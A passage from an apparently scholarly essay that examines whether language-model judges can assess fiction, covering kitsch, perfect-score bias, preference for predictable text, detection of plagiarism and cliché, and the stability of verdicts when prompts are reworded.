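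Many readers read to find out what happened and how people felt about it, and they aren't making a mistake when they prefer a story that spells these things out. Ingarden and Eco give reasons for valuing stories that leave things open to interpretation, but a reader can understand those reasons and still prefer explicit ones.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models systematically produce kitsch because of how companies train them. In their experiment, readers found AI stories kitschier than human ones once the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by the word. They propose that this tendency toward kitsch explains why people in controlled studies often rate AI work above human work, even though critics find the AI work more hollow.

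People can recognise kitsch and still enjoy it, so a judge's preference between two stories doesn't show whether it has noticed the sentimentality in one of them. It's better to define sentimentality, ask the judge which story is more sentimental, and compare its answer with those of readers given the same definition. If the judge can pick out the kitsch and still prefers it, it has an unfashionable taste, not an inability to recognise kitsch.

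### A hundred stories with perfect scores

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a judge with human readers on 200 very short stories. Half came from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. Five models wrote the other half, twenty stories each, from other prompts on the same forum: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nobody told the readers or the judge who had written each story.

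The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that had written none of the stories. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions. In early trials Tutone and colleagues had asked for all eleven scores at once, and the scores tended to rise and fall together, as if one impression were colouring the rest. So they put each question separately, in a fresh conversation, and ran the whole procedure three times. These are the mean scores on eight of the dimensions:

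| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
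| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The human readers saw little difference between the two groups of stories. The differences were statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven dimensions, and Tutone and colleagues conclude that it is strongly biased towards machine writing.

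The judge's preference for the AI stories is weak evidence of incapacity. Readers, on average, also rated those stories higher on ten of the eleven dimensions, all except surprise, so the judge mostly leaned the same way they did. It favoured the AI stories by 0.10 points on creativity, compared with the readers' 0.11, and by less than half the readers' margin on elaboration. Its margin was clearly larger than theirs on most other dimensions, most of all novelty, but a reader who loves polish might produce similar margins without missing anything in the stories.

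The readers and the judge may have read different texts. About 91% of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian, with the human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro. A good translation by a language model removes misspellings and clumsy grammar, and probably some of the author's voice, which would make the human and AI stories more alike. If the judge read the original English, it may have scored the Reddit stories lower for fluency because they were in fact less fluent.

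The perfect scores are stronger evidence of failure. The judge gave all hundred AI stories a 5 on six dimensions (effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity). Five different models wrote the stories, to a hundred different prompts, yet the judge rated none of them more original or valuable than another. Human readers' scores for the same stories varied by roughly a point around the average. Some of that spread comes from which readers scored which stories, but probably not all of it.

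Someone with a taste for AI-typical prose should like some examples of it more than others, just as a lover of detective stories has favourites. A reader could conceivably find all hundred stories equally and supremely valuable, but that reader couldn't help developers choose between two AI writers, which is the job they most often give a judge.

If AI stories resemble one another, as the researchers quoted by 404 Media suggest, there is less variation for the judge to detect, which would explain a narrow range of scores. It doesn't explain why the scores didn't vary at all, or why they were all at the top of the scale for originality, which Tutone and colleagues defined as statistical rarity and the avoidance of clichés. A hundred similar stories shouldn't all get a perfect mark for rarity. However, the judge saw one story at a time, so it couldn't compare each story with the other ninety-nine.

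The judge's instructions are a better defence. Human raters used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's prompt described a 5 as clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the quality. Under that wording, a good story and a superb one can both deserve a 5 for elaboration, because both contain plenty of detail. The judge also gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so nearly all of them must have got the top mark too. The scale therefore had very little room to separate any two competent stories, whoever wrote them.

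So the judge, used in this way, failed to discriminate among the AI stories, and a difference in taste can't explain that. The model may still be able to perceive the differences, and showing it pairs of the AI stories would begin to test this. An even easier test would be to delete the ending of a story that got six perfect scores and score it again. If the new version also got a 5 for effectiveness, which the prompt defined partly as complete and convincing storytelling, a fondness for the style couldn't explain the score.

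The judge's prompt contains one such check by accident. Effectiveness, as defined there, depends partly on whether the story satisfies the writing prompt, and usefulness depends almost entirely on this. But the judge received only the story and the definition. It was instructed to answer 3 and note insufficient evidence if the text was ambiguous or too short to judge. A careful reader would have asked to see the writing prompt, but the judge gave the AI stories 5 for effectiveness every time and an average of 4.07 for usefulness. Perhaps it guessed the writing prompt from the story, which is often easy, but almost any coherent story would satisfy a prompt guessed from it.

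On the human stories, where its scores did vary, the judge's ranking agreed only slightly with the readers'. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of stories that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. A value of 0.31 means agreement on about 65% of the untied pairs, and 0.01 is a coin toss.

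These low figures are weaker evidence about the judge than they seem, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. The readers' own ranking was therefore noisy, and even a perfect judge could not have matched it closely. The result for surprise is the most suspicious, since the judge did somewhat better on other questions with equally few ratings. But readers differ in which twists surprise them, and the correlation doesn't show whether the judge missed the twists or found them familiar.

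### Does familiarity explain the preference?

One possible reason a Llama model would favour stories by GPT, Claude and other models is that it finds them easy to predict. The better a model can predict a text, the lower the text's surprise score. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to get a low surprise score from it. If it also gave higher marks to text with low surprise scores, it would seem to favour itself even if it couldn't recognise its own work. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that this happens. As Nik Khah and Bahreini summarise their result, judges score predictable text higher than human raters do, whoever wrote it. On this account, self-preference is a preference for familiar text, and it would extend to text by any other model with similar habits.

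The scores in the Italian experiment fit this up to a point. Tutone and colleagues found that stories with higher perplexity, and so a higher surprise score, tended to get lower marks from the judge on all eleven dimensions, including originality and novelty. A more predictable story can still be more original, because it can put a startling idea into ordinary sentences. But AI stories are usually more predictable than human ones, so anything else that made the judge prefer AI stories would produce the same correlation. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation disappeared or turned very slightly positive, though the judge's scores for them hardly varied.

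The human readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with correlations of –0.23 for effectiveness and –0.21 for elaboration. Some unpredictable text is disjointed, so a mild preference for predictable text may be a sensible response to quality.

A preference for familiar text also can't easily explain Heilig's results. Text that combines a cryptographic hash with a haemorrhaging corpus should have a very high surprise score, yet GPT rated it highly. Perhaps later models have produced so much prose like this that it is now predictable to them, but without their token probabilities that is a guess. The two complaints seem more likely to have different causes, with literary-sounding words behind one and smooth, familiar prose behind the other.

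### Does training teach a judge to like the predictable?

Nik Khah and Bahreini investigated whether such a preference comes from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They suspected that training that makes a model write more predictably might also make it reward predictable writing when it judges. If so, a model that learned to write more originally would get no credit for it from such a judge.

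The researchers had each of the seven small checkpoints from the scrambled-text check write twenty stories for each of ten prompts. They then used a base model from the other family to measure how predictable each story was, given its writing prompt. They added the prompt after scoring stories without it, when the model had no information about the subject and a story consisting of the single word "Silence" got a surprise score of 6.2.

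Training made the models' stories more predictable. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 models had surprise scores 7 to 9% lower than stories by their base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models scored 24 to 25% lower than stories by theirs. After the first stage of Zephyr's training, the average score fell from 2.105 to 1.581, which means the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%.

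Much of what the trained models learned seems to be a style that assistants share. The researchers measured how much more familiar each story was to a family's trained model than to its base model. Repeating the measurement with the other family's two models gave similar results story by story, with correlations of 0.68 for the OLMo-2 stories and 0.80 for the Zephyr stories. This may help explain how one company's judge could like stories written by another company's model.

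Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted the judge's chance of choosing story $x$ over story $y$ with the formula

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\ln L_x - \ln L_y),$$

where $s$ is a story's surprise score and $L$ its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when the lengths are equal. When they asked which story was "better", the question on which every judge had passed the scrambled-text check, the values of $b$ were:

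| Stage of the judge's training | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | –0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | –0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | –0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final | –0.069 | – |

These effects are small. The two stories in an average OLMo-2 pair differed in surprise score by 0.40, so the base judge gave the more predictable story an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points. Training barely increased that advantage. In Zephyr, training moved the judge slightly, if at all, towards the less predictable story.

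The estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten prompts. At 95% confidence, training could have increased the preference for the predictable story by up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. A shift of 2.7 points would roughly double the OLMo-2 base judge's preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini can therefore rule out a large change in these models but not a modest one, which could add up if a developer used the judge for thousands of training steps.

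The researchers point out another weakness in the comparison. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so the more predictable one usually differed in other ways too. It might have been more coherent, for example, or blander. A growing dislike of blandness could have hidden a growing liking for predictability. The researchers tried to fix this with a second experiment on stories that differed only in predictability, but the methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also broke some of them, and too few sound pairs remained.

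No judge saw stories from its own model family in these pairs, so the experiment doesn't test self-preference in the narrow sense. A judge with 7 billion parameters choosing between two stories may also behave differently from one with 70 billion giving marks out of 5. The result still counts against the idea that post-training gives the writer and the judge the same narrow taste. But post-training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length, which could raise the scores of AI stories even if the judges have no preference for their style.

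### What human readers prefer

Ordinary readers often share the liking for ornate, AI-typical prose that people find suspicious in a judge, as the business students did in the datasets that Marco and colleagues pooled. In an online experiment published in 2024, lay readers rated poems that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of well-known poets higher than poems by the poets themselves on qualities including rhythm and beauty.

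These readers have made no mistake if they just like clear, regular poems. But the researchers who ran the poetry experiment suggested that some readers had mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. A reader might give a T. S. Eliot poem a low mark because it is hard work, which is a preference, or give it the same mark because he missed its meaning and thinks it has none, which is an error of discernment.

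Professional writers mostly dislike models' default style, but not everything a model writes. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained writers and lay readers compare passages without knowing which came from a person. When the model worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers preferred the human passage about 83% of the time. When the model had been fine-tuned on the complete works of the author it was imitating, trained writers preferred its passage 62% of the time. Lay readers generally favored the model's passages more than trained writers did.

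The reversal suggests that the experts had been reacting to features of the prose that further training could remove. It also suggests an experiment in which a judge sorts the same model's default and fine-tuned passages by style before saying which it prefers. A judge that sorts them correctly and prefers the default passages agrees with many lay readers, but one that can't sort them and gives them all full marks hasn't shown that it has a taste in prose.

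## Does the judge notice plagiarism and cliché?

A judge has to know other texts to detect plagiarism or cliché, whereas it can detect scrambled words or a contradiction, such as a vegetarian character eating a cheeseburger, from the text alone. A sentence copied from a famous novel may be the best one in the story, and nothing in it shows that it was copied.

A judge may recognise that words or a plot come from another work, mention this unprompted, and lower its originality score because of it. Recognising the borrowing doesn't guarantee the other two responses. A reader who recognises a line from *Hamlet* in a thriller may not think it worth mentioning, and one who mentions it may not mind. Competent readers disagree about how much borrowing matters, so only recognition is independent of taste.

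### When copying is the point

In 1924 the poet Blaise Cendrars published poems that he had cut, largely word for word, from an adventure novel by his friend Gustave Le Rouge. He admitted it about twenty years later and said he had wanted to prove to Le Rouge that Le Rouge was a poet. A reader of found poetry like this can admire the selection and the line breaks, even though the poet invented none of the words.

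An allusion works only if the reader recognises the borrowing. T. S. Eliot put a line by Edmund Spenser about the Thames into *The Waste Land*, and anyone who takes it for Eliot's own misses the contrast between Spenser's river and the dirty modern one. A pastiche imitates a style instead of borrowing words, and readers who know the style usually enjoy the pastiche more.

Jorge Luis Borges took the idea furthest in his 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Menard, a modern French writer, tries to write pages that match Cervantes's word for word, without copying them. The narrator compares two identical passages and finds Menard's far richer. He considers a remark about history routine praise when Cervantes writes it, but an astonishing idea when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of William James. The narrator is absurd, but he knows that the words are the same, and his argument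 depends on it.

A judge that recognises Le Rouge's sentences and still gives Cendrars full marks for originality is applying an arguable standard of originality. If it gives full marks because it takes the sentences for Cendrars's own, it has made a mistake. But the mistake may come from ignorance, since a reader who has never opened Le Rouge's novel can't recognise its sentences, however closely he reads. Before calling the mistake a failure of discernment, a tester has to establish that the judge can identify the source, for example by showing it the passage alone and asking who wrote it.

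### Famous novels in the slush pile

People are bad at spotting copied fiction when they have no reason to suspect it. In 1975 the writer Chuck Ross typed out 21 pages of Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award in 1969. He sent them to four publishers under the name Erik Demos, and all four turned them down. Later he sent the whole novel to thirteen agents and fourteen publishers, including Random House, which had published it, and none of them accepted or recognised it.

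One publisher replied that the first sample reminded them of Kosinski. They had recognised his style without realising that Kosinski had written the sample.

In 2007 David Lassman, the director of the Jane Austen Festival in Bath, sent opening chapters from Austen's novels to eighteen publishers and agents. He changed the titles and the characters' names but left the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* intact. Only one recipient, an editor at Jonathan Cape, replied that he had recognized the source. Penguin replied that the book seemed "really original and interesting", though it later indicated that probably nobody there had read the chapters.

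These hoaxes measure how publishers handle unsolicited manuscripts more than how well people read. Even an editor who recognised Austen might have sent the standard rejection to avoid corresponding with a crank. A language-model judge processes every word and has no correspondence to avoid, and its training data almost certainly included many copies of *Pride and Prejudice*. It should therefore beat this human baseline easily, at least for famous books.

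### Naming the author

Moëll provides some evidence that a judge can notice plagiarism. Besides damaging famous passages, he had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts in six tiers, from celebrated novels and magazine journalism down to posts on the forum 4chan. He then read R1's written reasoning to see whether it identified them. Without being asked, R1 named the author or the work in 6 of the 30 cases, four of them novels and two of them journalism from the second tier.

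R1 never named a source in the four lower tiers. This is not very surprising, since few readers could name the author of a wire report or a Reddit post. The figure of 6 is a minimum, because R1 may have recognised other texts without saying so.

Recognised texts scored higher on average. The four novels that R1 identified averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the one it didn't, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. In the journalism tier, recognised texts averaged 8.5 and the rest averaged 8.0. With so few texts, the recognised passages could easily have scored higher because they were better.

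Moëll also reports that R1 assigned recognised texts to the right tier less often than unrecognised ones (4 of 6 against 20 of 24). This result depends on an essay by Joan Didion, which R1 wrongly promoted to the literary tier. The paper counts Didion as recognised here, but its list of the texts that R1 identified doesn't include her. If the texts are grouped by that list, the figures become 5 of 6 and 19 of 24, and the apparent disadvantage of recognition disappears.

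To test whether fame was raising the scores, Moëll wrote a pastiche of each of the five novelists, with new characters and settings. The imitation of Toni Morrison begins "The barn remembered." In the first run, R1 gave the originals an average of 9.2 and the pastiches 8.0:

| Author imitated | Original | Pastiche |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison | 9 | 9 |
| García Márquez | 10 | 8 |
| Woolf | 10 | 8 |
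| Ishiguro | 9 | 7 |
| Baldwin | 8 | 8 |

The gap was slightly larger over five further runs, at 1.5 points. As Moëll admits, the comparison can't separate fame from quality, because a researcher's imitation of Virginia Woolf is probably worse than her own writing. The individual scores are also inconclusive. R1 hadn't recognised Baldwin's original and scored it no higher than its imitation, as one would expect if recognition were inflating the other scores. But R1 also scored Morrison's original no higher than its imitation, even though it had recognised the original. A fairer comparison would use the same novelists' little-known passages that human readers thought as good as the famous ones.

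No author's name appeared in R1's reasoning about the five pastiches in that first run. R1 may not have noticed the imitation, or the pastiches may not have been close enough to their models for it to notice. Asking it "Whose style does this resemble?" would have helped to tell which.

None of these texts was plagiarised. R1 correctly identified *Beloved*, and it was scoring quality, not originality. The experiment doesn't show what R1 would do if someone put Morrison's paragraph in the middle of their own story and submitted it.

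### With and without the source

A judge can fail to detect copying because it can't bring the source to mind or because it can't see the resemblance. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) separates the two, although its material is research proposals with planted plagiarism, not fiction. These are the rates at which two models detected it:

| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
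|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |
| A search of the literature | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The source itself | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Claude could evidently see the resemblance when given the source, so its 1.3% was almost entirely a failure of recall. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the cases. The paper also describes a language model's proposal whose method matched that of a published article step by step, as the article's authors confirmed. The paper warns that experts who aren't looking for plagiarism may mistake such proposals for new ideas.

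A judge would probably recall a famous novel more easily than an ordinary research paper, but obscure fiction is likely to pose a similar problem. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system in which language models assess whether one passage of fiction appropriates another under EU copyright law. The system compares passages it already has. According to the paper, checking a text against a whole library would need a separate search for possible sources.

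Ordinary software can do part of this job. The Creativity Index, a measure that Tutone and colleagues applied to their 200 short stories, looks for runs of words that also occur in a very large collection of web text. For a minimum length $L$, it computes

$$U_L(x) = \frac{\text{words of } x \text{ that are in no matching run of } L \text{ or more words}}{\text{all words of } x}$$

and adds up the results for lengths from 5 to 12. A passage copied from any text in the collection would score close to zero, whatever anyone thinks of copying. But the index can't detect a borrowed plot, and it is a poor measure of creativity more generally. Its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07, since most dull sentences are also new in the sense that nobody has written exactly those words before.

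Some evaluations assume that the judge can detect copying. In *LLM Review*, GPT-4o scored science-fiction stories on a scale whose lowest mark, 0, indicates "potential plagiarism with poor quality". GPT-4o can use that mark properly only if it recognises the source. The scale also has no obvious place for a story that is well written but plagiarised. *LLM Review* also checked novelty separately, by measuring how close the stories came in meaning to passages from 1,003 classic science-fiction novels.

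### Worn phrases and fresh ones

A cliché has no single owner, so recognising one means knowing that many people have used it. Take these two sentences:

> His hands were as cold as ice.

> His hands were as cold as taps.

A writer may have good reasons to choose "ice", for instance in the speech of a character who talks in clichés. But counting can establish which comparison is more common, and a language model should be able to identify it, because "ice" is the easier word to predict. A judge that gets this wrong has failed to recognise a cliché. If the judge identifies the more common comparison correctly and still prefers "ice", that may be its taste.

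Researchers have mostly studied the less clear-cut question of which phrases experts find fresh. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) hired 26 professional writers to read 100 passages closely, half from stories in *The New Yorker* and half written by two open models. Three writers judged each of 2,514 highlighted expressions on whether it made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. Expressions that met all three conditions counted as creative.

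The researchers compared the writers' judgments with a measure of how rare each expression's word sequences were in trillions of words of training text. The writers judged about 91% of the rarest quarter of expressions not creative. That figure is about the rarity measure, not language-model judges. It also makes the measure look worse than it is, because the writers called an expression novel in only about 7% of their individual judgments, so most expressions in any large group would be judged not creative. Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative.

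One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its word sequences are common. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is rare but, according to the annotation, didn't fit its context. A sympathetic reader might defend it, so whether a phrase fits its context is partly a matter of taste. But the phrases that don't fit also include plain contradictions, such as saying that Alice felt great and then "Despite being sad".

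Saakyan and colleagues then asked GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the novel expressions in a passage and, separately, the ones that didn't fit. They scored the answers with $F_1$, the same combination of precision and recall used for rhyme. All three models scored above 0.40 for novel expressions and below 0.20 for ill-fitting ones. Choosing at random would have given a precision of less than 1%, so the models clearly matched the writers' choices better than chance. Showing them examples made little difference. Four models that the researchers fine-tuned on the writers' judgments did worse than these three, although most of the four were much smaller.

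An $F_1$ of 0.40 is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. An expression counted as a correct answer if at least one of the three writers had chosen it, and the paper's totals imply that only one writer chose roughly two thirds or more of the highlighted expressions on each list. So another professional writer might not have matched the lists very closely either. The lower score for ill-fitting expressions may still reflect a real weakness, and a natural next step would be to test the models only on the expressions that all three writers rejected.

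In a separate test, expert readers compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers with imitations by language models. They tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions relative to its length. The number of ill-fitting expressions GPT-5 found did not predict their preferences.

### Do models mark what editors mark?

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. They asked 19 specialists what they meant by the word, then drew up a list of faults that includes repetition, formulaic sentence patterns, irrelevance, factual errors and an unsuitable tone. Professional copy-editors used the list to mark up news articles and short answers to search queries. The study included no fiction, and cliché was only a small part of what the researchers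 measured.

The editors called 34% of the articles slop. With the same guide, GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%. When GPT-5 did call a text slop, the editors agreed 38% of the time, hardly better than if it had chosen texts at random.

Leniency could reflect a difference in standards, and the editors agreed poorly on the overall label. One pair agreed less often than chance would predict. The passages they marked are more informative, because a reader with a high tolerance for slop can still point to the worst paragraph. The editors agreed much more on these passages. When one editor marked something in an article, another had marked the same text 65% to 80% of the time, measured by paragraph.

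The editors had also marked only about 14% of the text that GPT-5 marked, and GPT-5 found about 11% of the text they marked. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures, but they are just as low.) The models' overlap was measured character by character, a stricter test than the editors faced, so the gap between the models and the editors is smaller than these numbers suggest. A small model trained by the researchers for the task did better, with precision and recall of around 0.3. The explanations from o3-mini overwhelmingly cited a lack of substance and seldom mentioned tone, coherence or relevance, which the editors often raised. It may give more weight to substance, but under the guide it was supposed to mark every kind of fault.

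### A judge that finds almost nothing original

The Llama judge gave a hundred AI stories full marks for originality. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, got nearly the opposite result from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave it 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and asked it to score each from 1 to 5 for background, logic, development and originality. They counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Three of the human plots passed and none of the AI plots did.

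Lu and colleagues labelled all the human plots creative and all the AI plots uncreative. By that standard the judge was right about 51% of them, and they conclude that it does little better than guessing. That conclusion depends on the cutoff they chose. A 4 for originality meant "Refreshingly different with clever elements", and the prompt told the judge to be rigorous, so a strict critic could reasonably deny that mark to nearly every film.

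The judge's average scores were 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the AI ones, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the chance that a random human plot outscores a random AI plot is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.69-2.02}{\sqrt{0.76^2+0.55^2}}\right) \approx 0.76,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Human annotators who compared 100 pairs of these plots found the human one more creative in 88. The judge was therefore less reliable than people, but much better than a coin toss. It was a harsh marker that could tell the two groups apart.

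The scores also seem to depend more on the plot than on its wording. When the researchers gave the judge summaries of the same films from three websites, the average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. Averages can hide changes in individual films' scores, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge to recognise a familiar plot in new words.

Recognising that a story is unoriginal matters little if the judge ignores this in its overall verdict. In the Italian experiment, readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings of qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. Tutone and colleagues report that the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and were unrelated to its surprise scores. The judge may have treated rich detail as creativity. But it gave almost every story a 5 for creativity, so its correlations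 depend on the few stories that scored lower.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that planted copied passages in stories or poems and had judges score the results for originality. The closest finding is a by-product of other work. *Frankentext* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025) found that a Claude judge rated stories made largely of sentences from published books above ordinary AI stories, but nobody had asked the judge about copying.

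A direct test could start with unpublished stories, each with a gap of about a hundred words. One copy of each story would get a passage from a published book, with the names changed to fit. Another copy would get a passage that a good writer wrote for the same gap. Human readers who don't know the book should find the two passages equally good and equally well suited to the story. Otherwise, the judge might be responding to better prose or a clumsy join.

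Half the published passages should come from books that the judge can identify when it sees the passage alone. The other half should come from books published after its training ended. Let $s$ be the judge's average score for originality, with $n$ for new passages and $c$ for copied ones, and with $k$ for stories whose copied passage comes from a known book and $u$ for those where it comes from an unknown one. The quantity of interest is

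$$D = \big[s(n_k) - s(c_k)\big] - \big[s(n_u) - s(c_u)\big].$$

The second bracket measures any penalty that can't come from the judge's memory, such as one for a change of style. If $D$ is clearly positive, the judge marks down copied passages because it recognizes their source.

The question should be specific. "How original is this story?" lets in Cendrars and Menard, but an admirer of either could still say how much of the wording is the author's own. After the score, the researchers would ask whether any passage comes from another work, then reveal the source and ask for a new score. For the known books, the main outcomes would be:

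| Score lower for the copy at first? | Identifies the source when asked? | Score falls once told? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little further | It noticed the copying and counted it |
| No | Yes | Yes | It could recognise the source but didn't use this in scoring |
| No | No | Yes | It missed a source that it knows |
| No | Yes | No | It doesn't count copying against originality, or misunderstood the question |

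Some judges would report plagiarism in any passage if asked, so the researchers should ask the same questions about the newly written passages and count the false alarms. They should also repeat the control suggested for the locked piano and falsely tell the judge that some of the new passages come from a published novel.

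## Does the verdict hold when only the question, the order or the label changes?

Suppose a judge is asked "Which story is better?" and picks a story about a lighthouse over one about a divorce. When the question is reworded as "Which of these is the better story?", it picks the one about the divorce. The two questions mean the same thing and the stories haven't changed, so taste can't explain both verdicts.

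The argument depends on the change being irrelevant. Replacing "better" with "more creative", which reversed some judges' choices between stories and scrambled copies, is a poor test because the two words don't ask the same thing. Rewording the literary text is usually worse. The critic Cleanth Brooks argued in *The Heresy of Paraphrase* (1947) that the structure of a poem differs from that of the "statement" a reader can abstract from it. He thought a true poem was an experience "rather than any mere statement about experience". Take these two lines:

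> The kettle sings. I lay two plates
> and put the second one away.

A paraphrase might read "The kettle is boiling. I set out two plates, then return one of them to the cupboard." It keeps the events but loses the metre and the small shock of the second line. A judge that scored the paraphrase lower would be correctly responding to those losses.

Some philosophers reply that one can paraphrase the thoughts in a poem, and that nobody expects the paraphrase to be as beautiful. A tester can therefore use a paraphrase to check a judge's consistency only when the question is about the thoughts. For example, a judge should give the same answer for both versions when asked how many plates are left on the table, but it shouldn't be expected to rate them equally as poems.

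So the safe changes are mostly those made outside the text. Researchers have reworded the judge's instructions, swapped the order of the texts and changed the author's name, although changing the name is less safe than it seems.

### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took 880 items that people had already labelled and gave each one to 25 models under two differently worded instructions. For example, one instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and its partner asked "Is the following statement accurate?" If $P$ is the set of reworded pairs of prompts and $j(p)$ is the judge's decision on prompt $p$, the judge's score is

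$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,p')\in P}\delta\big(j(p),j(p')\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't. The score is simply the share of items on which rewording left the decision alone.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Most of the judges ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model is supposed to give its most probable answer every time, but in practice some still varied. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated prompts without changing a word, and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on these repeats:

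$$\Delta = \text{JSS}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{repeated}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording cost more agreement than mere repetition did. These were the average results:

| Task | Change in agreement due to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | –18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is correct | –5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | –4.5 points |
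| Choose the more relevant of two passages | –3.4 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when it was reworded.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to disagree with itself than a yes-or-no question does. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was high (4 or 5) or low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. Most of the disagreements were also by a single point on the scale. Scores from 1 to 10 probably vary in the same way, so the difference between a story's 7 and another's 8 may not mean much.

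The researchers had decided that a loss of less than 2 points didn't matter in practice. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, they could be confident of a larger loss only for coherence and factual correctness.

A judge can have a small $\Delta$ because its ratings were already inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only 2 points on coherence, but it gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 74% of the time, so it had less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where agreement on repeats is below 90%.

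The method assumes that the two instructions in a pair call for the same judgment. A program checked that they required the same labels in the same direction, but no independent reader confirmed that they meant the same thing. I doubt this matters much for "factually correct" and "accurate". It would matter more in a literary test, where "moving" and "affecting" may differ slightly in meaning.

### Twenty disagreements in a hundred

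To see what such figures could mean for fiction, suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories, always in the same order. Under a reworded question it gives a different verdict on 20 of them. When we repeat each question exactly, it gives a different verdict on 8. (These numbers are invented.)

For a given pair, let $p$ be the judge's chance of choosing the first story under one wording and $q$ its chance under the other. The chance of disagreement between the wordings is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The chance of disagreement on a repeat, averaged over the two wordings, is $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. Subtracting gives

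$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

So the gap between 20% and 8% is the average of $(p-q)^2$ over all pairs. It is zero only if the wording makes no difference to any pair.

We can't tell from the gap how many verdicts the wording changed. Perhaps the judge chooses at random on 16 pairs, which produces 8 disagreements whichever wording we use, and the new wording reverses its choice on 12 others. Or perhaps the new wording affects a third of the pairs, and takes the judge from always choosing the first story to choosing it 40% of the time. Both would give 20 disagreements between wordings and 8 between repeats, averaged over the two wordings. In the second case, repeating only the original question would have shown no disagreement, so it is worth repeating both wordings more than once.

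The 16 coin tosses needn't count against the judge, which may rate those stories equally. The 12 reversals can also come from near-indifference, even though no consistent taste would rank each of two stories above the other. At temperature zero, a judge that favours one story by 51 to 49 will choose it every time, and a rewording that shifts the split to 49 to 51 will reverse the verdict every time. A fair test should allow ties or read the probabilities, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did, and count a reversal as an error only when the preference was clear both times.

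A clear reversal proves that at least one of the verdicts depended partly on the wording when it should have depended on the stories, but it doesn't prove that the judge misread either story.

### Wine from the same bottle

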